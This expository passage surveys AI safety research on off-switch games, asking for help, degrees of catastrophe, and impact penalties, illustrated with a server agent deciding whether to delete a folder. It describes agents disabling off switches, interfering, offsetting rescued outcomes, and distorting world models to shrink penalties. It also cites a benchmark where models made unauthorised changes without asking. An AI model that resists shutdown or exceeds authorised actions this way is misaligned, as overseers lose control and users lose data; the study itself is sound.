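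The designer still has to choose values for both the harm and the timescale. M stands in for the harm H, and a larger M weakens the guarantee about how fast the agent learns. The discount factor γ sets the timescale, because each random takeover has to last long enough to show the delayed results of the mentor's actions. In round 1,000, a takeover lasts about 115 steps if γ is 0.99 and about 12 if it is 0.9.

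### Why an agent might let people stop it

In these designs, a rule written by the designer makes the agent defer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent would choose to defer because deferring serves its goal. In their model, a robot considers an action that has value U to a person. The robot wants what is best for the person but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

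A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value of U when every negative value counts as 0. The best the robot can do without waiting is max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to wait is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's expected gain from letting itself be stopped is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action's utility, U, could be either positive or negative. Being stopped is useful to the robot because it shows that the action would have been bad.

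The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose deleting the folder is worth 100 points if nobody needs it and −600 if someone does. The last column shows how often the administrator could make the wrong decision before the agent would do better by deleting without asking.

| Chance that someone needs the folder | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking a perfect administrator | Gain from asking | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
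|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| 1% | 93 | 99 | 6 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.3 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

At 0.1%, an administrator who is right 99 times out of 100 is no longer worth asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more realistic model of a person, who makes fewer errors when more is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't.

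*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalizes this result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the person makes errors, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

In all of these models, the agent decides whether to ask based on its own confidence, which may be misplaced. An agent that is wrongly certain that the folder contains old installers sees no reason to ask, although this is when asking would help most. The incentive to defer therefore depends on good calibration, which is hard to achieve for rare losses.

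An agent may also do better by sometimes acting alone even if it is well calibrated and the person is rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a file-deletion example. A user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code works on. Neither knows both, and all four combinations are equally likely:

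| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer. This works better because the user then knows that any question is about the newer code.

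If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could safely leave every decision to the user. However, Garber and colleagues also prove that limited communication can make the best assistant defer to the user less than it would with no communication at all. A good question from the server agent would include what it found in the folder, since the administrator may know the deadline but not the folder's contents.

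### When a question is worth the delay

The off-switch game assumes that asking is free, and Garber and colleagues note that its main results depend on this. On a real server, the administrator may take half an hour to answer. Suppose the agent would otherwise delete the folder, the chance that someone needs it is p, and a reliable answer takes D minutes. Asking prevents an expected harm of p·H and costs c·D in delay, so the agent should ask if

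H/c > D/p

With p at 10% and a 30-minute wait, the agent should ask for help if losing the files would be worse than 300 minutes of delay. With p at 0.1%, the loss would have to be worse than 30,000 minutes of delay, or about three weeks. So the agent still needs to know how bad the harm is relative to the delay, which it didn't know at the start.

The learning guarantees avoid this comparison by treating regret and the number of questions as separate objectives. Plaut and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2025 paper that the two could be combined, but that it is unclear how to choose the trade-off. Their theorems show that an agent can eventually ask for help only rarely, but they don't settle whether it should ask about this folder while the disk is filling up.

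The agent may also not know D, because the administrator could be asleep or on leave. It could then follow the ski-rental rule and delete after a fixed wait, but to set the length of that wait it needs to know both the expected harm from deleting and the harm from delay. If the loss would be catastrophic, the agent should never treat silence as permission.

Still, asking can be worthwhile without an estimate of H/c. The agent can send a message in a second and keep checking the folder while it waits. The administrator also knows things the agent can't find out, including the deadline, so one question can supply both missing quantities. "Does anyone need this, and when do you need the space?" is more useful than a simple request for permission, like many confirmation prompts in current products.

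A mentor's answers can be wrong as well as late. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never have taken. For example, an administrator who would never write a line that follows a link to another disk might miss one when approving a 40-line clean-up script. This is a reason for an agent to ask what the administrator would do, like the agents in these theorems, instead of asking for approval of a plan.

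In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), an agent requests answers from an expert and may then correct them. It learns which answers are worth requesting while it is still learning how to correct them, and the paper bounds the total regret from mistakes in both tasks. This could help a company whose agents ask the same few people thousands of questions, but an agent with one question about one folder has little chance to learn how far to trust the reply.

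### How bad a loss must be to count as a catastrophe

An agent needs some idea of what counts as a catastrophe to decide when to insist on an answer. Plaut and colleagues use the word for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. That definition would also include minor losses, such as deleting the only copy of a blurred photograph.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a definition with degrees. It compares the agent's expected performance, V, with two reference values. The baseline value, V₀, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is what they would get if the world followed a course unrelated to what they want. Formally, that course is independent of their preferences and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer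 program can describe. Performance is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V₀

A robot that breaks a vase lowers V slightly below the baseline, which counts as catastrophic only for a tiny η. An agent that undoes everything people have built reaches an η of 1. In one of the paper's examples, a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 is about halfway to an η of 1.

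The paper also gives an example from the game Minecraft, in which a player builds a city out of blocks. Short programs can fill the world with air or random blocks, but they can't produce a city that the player would like. On a server, the equivalent of such a world would be a disk full of zeros or random data.

The researchers chose this reference point over the worst possible outcome because they are concerned with agents that cause damage while pursuing another goal. A malicious agent could build a city that the player detests, for instance one where every building looks like a giant spider, which would be worse than destroying the player's city.

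Applying this definition still requires knowing what people value, because both reference values depend on it. A companion paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. A designer would need a prohibitive amount of information to specify a safe objective. Under some conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities avoids the catastrophe and still lets the agent do useful work.

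Because V is an average, the definition also treats some different risks alike. An agent with a 1% chance of destroying everything, and no effect otherwise, has an η of 0.01, and so does an agent that is certain to destroy 1% of what people have. Someone who cares most about avoiding total loss would consider the first agent worse.

The definition also doesn't distinguish reversible losses from permanent ones, so which counts as the greater catastrophe can depend on the timescale set by the discount factor, γ. For example, permanently losing a folder that provides a tenth of the server's value has an η of 0.1 whatever γ is. A ten-step outage that makes the whole server useless has an η of 0.65 if γ is 0.9, but only 0.01 if γ is 0.999.

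## Impact measures that penalise change to the world

If nobody is available to answer an agent's questions, its designer could try to list in advance everything the agent must not damage. As the example of the robot and the vase showed, such a list is hard to finish, and it gets longer as agents become more capable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of a very powerful AI that could filter spam from an account by shutting down the internet. Even with much weaker agents, people who write checklists for grading them often can't anticipate side effects like an unrequested item in a shopping cart, according to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026).

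An impact measure avoids the list by penalising change in general. In the usual form, the agent maximises

task reward − λ·d(current state; baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the current state is from it, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of impact. Suppose the penalty λ·d is 5 points for breaking a vase and also for breaking some eggs. A robot that would lose 2 points by going around the vase goes around it, while one that earns 50 points for making an omelette breaks the eggs. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions because a ban would rule out the omelette however much people wanted it.

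### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the AI's start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI should act so that the future looks much the same whether or not the signal got through.

They describe the future by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the list of all their values, the impact is

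R = max over v of |P(V = v | AI on) − P(V = v | AI off)|

The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. Most of them don't matter in their own right, but the hope is that with millions or billions of them, an AI could not take over the world without disturbing many. The designer has to leave out variables tied directly to the AI, such as its electricity use. Armstrong and Levinstein also cap the task reward but not the penalty, so that a huge reward can't outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

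Taken literally, the formula can miss large effects. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes". Each combination of values then has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI makes one variable certain to be "yes", half of the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible. No combination's probability changes by more than about one in a million, so the measured impact is almost zero even though the AI controls one of the variables. Adding up the sizes of the changes and halving the total would instead give an impact of 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their formula could work, and this measure is one candidate.

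They also suggest checking how much turning on the AI would change the expected success of many different goals. Later researchers built a similar idea into programs they could test.

### Counting the states that are harder to reach

An agent that knows which actions lead to which states can measure impact by asking what it can no longer bring about. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

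R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the agent's best chance of ever getting there.

The simplest measure built on this is unreachability, 1 − R(current state; baseline). It is 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If the baseline is a world in which all hundred vases are intact, the agent therefore has no further reason to spare the other 99 once it has broken one.

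Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|)·Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. The measure is the average loss of reachability, and states that become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

If we ignore the robot's position and the time it needs to move, a room with two vases has four states: both vases intact, only the left one intact, only the right one intact, and both broken. A robot that has broken nothing can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so relative reachability is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, so relative reachability is 3/4.

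Relative reachability distinguishes only weakly between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred. By the same calculation, breaking the first vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, breaking the second removes half of the remainder, and so on. The total penalty for all hundred is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using feedback from people, but this would require some of the knowledge about values that the designer was trying to do without.

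### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) expect that people will give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what it would need to pursue the right goal. Nobody can tell the agent what that goal is, but an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue that one too. A robot that spills paint in a factory, for example, makes every goal that involves a clean floor harder to achieve.

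Their method is attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which are rewards for other goals. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares an action with the no-op, ∅, which is doing nothing for one step:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

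The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ·Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) values, so that the result does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the room with two vases, suppose one auxiliary reward gives a point for each step that the left vase is intact, and another does the same for the right vase. With γ at 0.9, each reward has a value of 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the left vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20, so the impact is 0.5. Breaking both vases has an impact of 1.

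This example assumes the designer already knew that vases matter. Turner and his co-authors instead gave every state a random number between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary reward. With two vases, the highest reward among the four possible arrangements averages 0.8. After the robot breaks one vase, the higher reward of the two remaining arrangements averages 0.67, so the impact is (0.8 − 0.67)/0.8, or about 0.17. The table extends the calculation to a hundred vases.

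| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | AUP, one reward per vase | AUP, many random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 of 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |
| 90 of 100 | 1 | Almost 1 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| 100 of 100 | 1 | Almost 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With random rewards, a robot can break 90 of the 100 vases with almost no penalty. The ten vases left still allow 1,024 arrangements, and one of these will usually suit a random goal nearly as well as the best original arrangement. Random rewards that work in a small world can therefore fail in a large one, unless they have more structure.

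AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the off switch would increase its abilities compared with doing nothing. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

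### The choice of baseline

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues use a small model of a sushi restaurant to show its flaw. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which takes the same time whether or not it touches the dish. But nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. The researchers call this behaviour interference. On a server, a similar agent might stop other programs from deleting their own temporary files.

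The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the motive for interference, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test world, a vase is moving toward the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as an impact at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, which is called offsetting. A server agent that had saved the company's orders from a full disk would have a similar reason to fill the disk again.

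AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by breaking the vase later. This baseline misses delayed effects unless the designer also compares forecasts of what would follow from acting and from doing nothing.

Some offsetting is desirable. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. Stepwise inaction does not encourage the robot to close the door.

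Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel for a moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. If a full disk would corrupt the 400-gigabyte folder, the server agent could likewise delete the folder with little measured impact.

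### Tests in small grid worlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in 2018 and 2019, in worlds with at most dozens of states and usually one thing the agent could damage. The experiments are dated, but they show clearly which part of a design causes which mistake.

Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and the AUP measure. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each world and used a score hidden from the agent to check whether it behaved as the designers wanted. In the sushi world, the agent interfered when relative reachability or the AUP measure was combined with the starting-state baseline, but not when either was combined with the other two. Unreachability passed this test only because the agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever it did.

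In the vase world, most measures led the agent to offset when used with the inaction baseline. Relative reachability avoided this when γ was 1, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so there was no penalty to offset. In the world where a box blocks the way, unreachability failed with every baseline, because it penalised the safer route as much as the one that traps the box in a corner. With the other two measures, the agent took the safer route.

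The researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. Their results therefore show that each world had a suitable weight, but not that a designer who didn't know the harm could have found it.

Turner and his co-authors used five worlds. In four of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, and it should do so without:

- pushing a crate into a corner
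- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

In the fifth, it earned the point for rescuing a vase and should not put it back on the belt. A side effect subtracted 2 points from a hidden score. The researchers also changed one part of AUP at a time to see which parts mattered:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
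| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The version of relative reachability in the table failed two tests because it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and his co-authors expect it would pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences, so the table is not evidence that goals are a better basis for a penalty than states. Every agent with a penalty in the table had a perfect model of its world. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time.

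The most surprising result was that AUP needed so few auxiliary rewards. The default was 30 random ones, but five were enough in the crate world. If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, the designer would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. The researchers conclude that these abilities tend to increase and decrease together.

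### Larger worlds and language-model agents

In the same year, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Its worlds have billions of possible states, and one disturbed cell can set off a chain of changes. The paper concluded that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

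Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then ran AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent's task was to build grey patterns or remove red ones. A hidden score measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which its task did not mention. Compared with an agent trained in the same way without a penalty, AUP had these results:

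| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% as many | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |

A simpler method penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. It protected the green patterns well in the three tasks where the world was otherwise static. When new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, as expected with a starting-state baseline.

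Adding more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects in the small worlds, but in SafeLife, AUP performed poorly with more than two. The researchers could not fully explain this difference. The compressed view may have given the auxiliary reward the structure that random numbers lack, since a cruder random reward worked well on only one of the four tasks. So AUP can work in a large world, but it is not clear when it will.

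An agent on a real server also sees only part of its world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives this as the main reason impact measures remain limited to fairly simple settings. Nobody can list every possible state of a company's computers, or calculate the best way to pursue each of 30 goals from each state.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids that calculation by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from other language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. In a text-based adventure game, five smaller models scored each option for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the reward stayed about the same. However, the method is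 no longer neutral about values, because people chose which qualities the models should score. It also adjusts the penalty weight after observing violations, and Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

Other researchers have replaced the general measure with a list of permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. When a request was ambiguous, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails matched, the models went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time.

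This approach measures whether the agent kept to its instructions, not how much harm it did. It works when someone can write the list. The server agent has no such list, and under the benchmark's rule for ambiguous requests, it would have to ask before deleting anything.

### Effects that nobody can predict

A basic objection to all impact measures is that every action changes the world enormously in the long run. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who lifts a finger. The movement slightly alters the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so a different person is born. If all such effects count, every action has a huge impact and the penalty can't distinguish between them.

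Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only predictable effects should count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The breakfast has a low impact because, beforehand, it hardly changed either candidate's chance of winning. If the AI could predict how breakfast would affect the vote, the same meal would rightly have a high impact, because the AI could use it to choose the winner.

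This reply makes measured impact depend on what the agent knows. If an agent does not know that a synchronisation program will delete every other copy of a folder, it will underestimate both the impact and the harm of deleting that folder. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could lower its penalty by changing its model of the world until it believed that its actions had little effect. They found little research on this problem.

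### Whose idea of a large change

Even when changes are predictable, an impact measure needs some way to weigh their importance. Naiff and Goel retell an argument in which an AI discovers that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Similarly, deleting 400 gigabytes of old installers from a company's server is a far greater change, measured in bytes, than deleting a two-kilobyte encryption key, even if the company can't read any of its backups without that key.

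An impact measure therefore needs some information about what people care about. Naiff and Goel argue that this is easier to supply than a full account of human values, since people who disagree about whether an event is good may agree that it is important. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, the agent can use the highest estimate, since overestimating loses some useful work but does no damage. The agent can also rely on indirect signs. For example, the moon's disappearance would be a large impact even for someone who cared only about its effects on Earth.

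They suggest training a model on people's ratings of impact. This would help with the encryption key, since most administrators would rate its loss as serious. It would help less with the folder. People would agree that destroying the only copy of a laboratory's measurements is a large impact, but the agent does not know that the folder holds the only copy.

### Useful effects and the effects of many agents

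People use agents to change things, and a general penalty on change also applies to good changes, including ones as large as curing a disease. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a milder form of this trade-off in a test with language models. Agents working for different teams did each other favours, some of which harmed a team that was absent. A penalty for harmful favours, which was narrower than a penalty on all change, reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier favours had caused seemed to let agents keep helping while choosing safer methods.

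Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the effects people want. For instance, the designer can leave an AI's written answer out of the impact calculation, so that the AI can give useful advice but has no reason to seek influence in any other way. The answer itself could still be dangerous. On a server, the designer could exempt the amount of free space, and the penalty would then cover everything else the agent changes while freeing space.

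Their more unusual proposal uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser. Each AI calculates one of the two coordinates for aiming the laser, assuming that the other AI is switched off. If that were true, the laser would miss, so each AI can give its coordinate and still regard its impact as low. Because both AIs are in fact switched on, the laser hits the asteroid and saves the Earth.

The same reasoning can cause harm by accident. Suppose two servers hold the only two copies of the laboratory's data, and a separate agent cleans up each one. Each agent sees that the other copy exists and concludes that deleting its own will change very little. If both delete their copies at the same time, the data is lost. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call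 this a patch that doesn't prove no other problem remains. A server agent that ignored the other agent and its work would still count the second copy as safe.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the future options of a single agent, and calls for theory about when a supervisor can still intervene in a growing group of agents that depend on one another.

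A single agent could also create the problem by building another program to help it. AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself can do, so they may miss the power of a helper it builds but does not control. Naiff and Goel explain that this can defeat a limit on gaining abilities, though not a limit on losing them. Measures like Armstrong and Levinstein's are less vulnerable because they compare whole worlds, whichever program caused the change.

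### Replacing the question of value

Suppose the server agent earns 100 points for freeing the space, and deleting the folder has a measured impact of 0.5. If there is an empty backup drive, any λ above zero leads the agent to move the folder there instead, because that move is reversible and so has an impact close to 0. Under relative reachability and AUP, the agent has to work out whether it could restore the files, instead of whether anyone needs them, and it can often do this by looking for backups and other copies.

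If there is no backup drive, the agent deletes the folder when λ is below 200 and keeps it when λ is higher. The penalty λ·d now takes the place of the expected harm, so the designer needs some idea of H to set λ. A single λ also can't be right for every folder. If the agent can restore neither a folder of worthless log files nor the laboratory's measurements, and both have an impact of 0.5, it will delete both or keep both.

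These measures also assume that doing nothing is acceptable. With stepwise inaction, the no-op is never penalised, so the agent's only reason to hurry is the task reward it loses by waiting. If the administrator's goal awards 100 points for free space no matter when the agent achieves it, an agent with a high λ will keep the folder while the disk fills up and the orders stop, and its measured impact will be zero.

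## How heavily to penalise impact and how far ahead to look

An impact penalty turns the question about risk and delay into two settings. The penalty weight λ represents the harm relative to the value of the task. The look-ahead, which is how far into the future the agent compares acting with doing nothing, represents the timescale. A designer who knew the harm and the timescale could calculate both settings, but one who doesn't has to find them another way.

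### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the most obvious way to choose λ. The designer starts with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers it gradually until the agent does something useful. They don't think this is especially safe, because the range between doing nothing and doing damage may be tiny. The designer could lower λ a million times with no effect, and the next step could skip the safe range.

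The server shows how this can happen. Deleting the folder earns 100 points and has an impact of 0.5. Suppose the agent could instead clear some program caches, which is harmless and has an impact of 0.1. Whether any λ leads it to do this depends on how many points the caches are worth:

| Points for clearing the caches | Does nothing | Clears the caches | Deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | λ above 300 | λ from 175 to 300 | λ below 175 |
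| 21 | λ above 210 | λ from about 198 to 210 | λ below about 198 |
| 15 | λ above 200 | Never | λ below 200 |

In the second row, a designer who lowers λ from 220 to 190 misses the safe range. The third row has no safe range, because clearing the caches earns fewer points per unit of impact than deleting the folder does.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection is that the safe range may be empty for almost any task. If people can tell that a powerful AI did something, they may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. Every useful action would then have a large impact, and the AI could avoid that only by doing nothing.

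*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant where, for a different reason, no λ works. An AI is rewarded for production and penalised for each kilogram of waste, regardless of its toxicity. It picks the reaction that produces the least waste for its output, even though that waste may be toxic and another reaction would produce a larger amount of harmless waste. A high λ stops production altogether, and any λ low enough to allow production may lead the AI to release toxic waste.

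### What the parameter sweep found

Turner and colleagues are more optimistic about lowering λ until the agent is effective. They tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) with many values of λ in five small worlds, using the version that learns without a model of its world. With small values, the agent began to push the crate into the corner. With any value above 1, it never reached the goal.

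The limit of 1 comes from how impact is measured. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary reward. The penalty therefore equals the agent's whole ability to pursue those rewards. Dividing the penalty by that same number gives an impact of exactly 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing.

This gives the designer a known starting point, but the limit is unrelated to how much harm the agent could cause, and it depends on the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues prove that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. An administrator who awards 400 points for the folder instead of 100 therefore makes the agent less careful, unless someone also raises λ.

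A sweep like this is harmless in a simulation, where the researchers can restore the crate and try again. On a live server, the designer may learn that λ is too low only after the agent has deleted something important. *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings* (2025) recommends setting a similar weight according to the typical size of the harm, with higher values for irreversible harms and safety-critical tasks. This is sensible, but a designer can't follow it without knowing how large the harm is likely to be.

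### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer can also avoid choosing λ directly. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can correspond to a limit on impact, so the designer could tell the agent to free as much space as possible with an impact of at most 0.1. People may find it easier to state a limit than to say how much reward should offset each unit of impact.

Another option is to limit how much task performance the agent may give up. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes such a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first and reduces side effects within an allowed loss of performance, called slack. If the slack is 20 points, the server agent picks the plan with the least impact among those that earn at least 80. The administrator could express slack as time, for example by saying that the space can wait until tomorrow.

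*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses this order. Its agent first rules out actions that would be unacceptable for those they affect, then chooses among the rest to pursue its own objective.

The order matters most when the two aims conflict. If deleting the folder is the only plan that earns 80 points, an agent that puts the task first deletes it no matter how valuable the files are, while an agent that puts the limit on harm first leaves it alone no matter how urgent the task is. Neither agent has to compare harm with delay, because its designer has already decided which to ignore in a conflict.

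### Adjusting the weight after each loss

If an agent makes many similar decisions, it can adjust its caution as it goes. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a simple rule for this. After each decision the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. If a larger λ means more caution, the rule is

new λ = old λ + η·(ℓ − ε)

where ε is the average loss the designer will accept and η is the step size. Suppose ε is 5%, η is 10, and deleting a folder that someone needs counts as a loss of 1. Each such deletion raises λ by 9.5, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.5. The two balance when one deletion in 20 is harmful.

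The rule comes with a guarantee that makes no assumption about how the world works. After t decisions, the average loss is at most

ε + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/t

where λ₁ is the starting value, λ_safe is a value cautious enough to keep losses acceptably low, and K is the number of steps that this caution takes to work. If λ starts at 100, λ_safe is 200 and K is 1, the average loss over 1,000 deletions is at most 6.1%.

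The proof is that every loss above the target raises λ, so the total excess loss can be large only if λ has risen a long way. But λ can't rise far beyond λ_safe, because at that level the losses fall back to an acceptable rate.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds but hit someone, and a very cautious one never got across. With the rule and a large enough η, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest η they tried, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. The designer therefore still has to choose the timescale on which the agent reacts.

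This approach can't protect against a first loss that nobody can undo, because the agent sees each loss only after acting. The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. If one deletion in 1,000 destroys a laboratory's only measurements and the others are harmless, the loss rate is 0.1%, far below the 5% target. Because no loss can count as more than 1, losing the measurements counts the same as losing any other folder that someone needed.

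A run of good luck also makes the agent less careful. Suppose every folder is worth 100 points and λ starts at 200, so the agent deletes only folders with an impact below 0.5. After 200 harmless deletions, λ has fallen to 100 and the agent will delete any folder with an impact below 1, although it has learned nothing about rare, very valuable folders.

Late reports also weaken the guarantee. Overman and Bayati, whose method uses the same rule, show that if the agent learns of a loss up to D decisions late, the bound rises by D/(t + 1). If people notice missing files only after another 500 deletions, the bound on the loss rate over the first 1,000 rises by about 50 percentage points.

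Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that sets λ before the agent acts, using records of similar past decisions. The designer picks the least cautious value whose average loss over n past cases would have been at most

ε − (1 − ε)/n

The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε. To promise a loss rate of 1 in 10,000, the designer needs at least 9,999 past cases, even if none of them would have led to a loss. This version also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones and that more caution never increases the loss. The second assumption is false when the disk is about to fill up.

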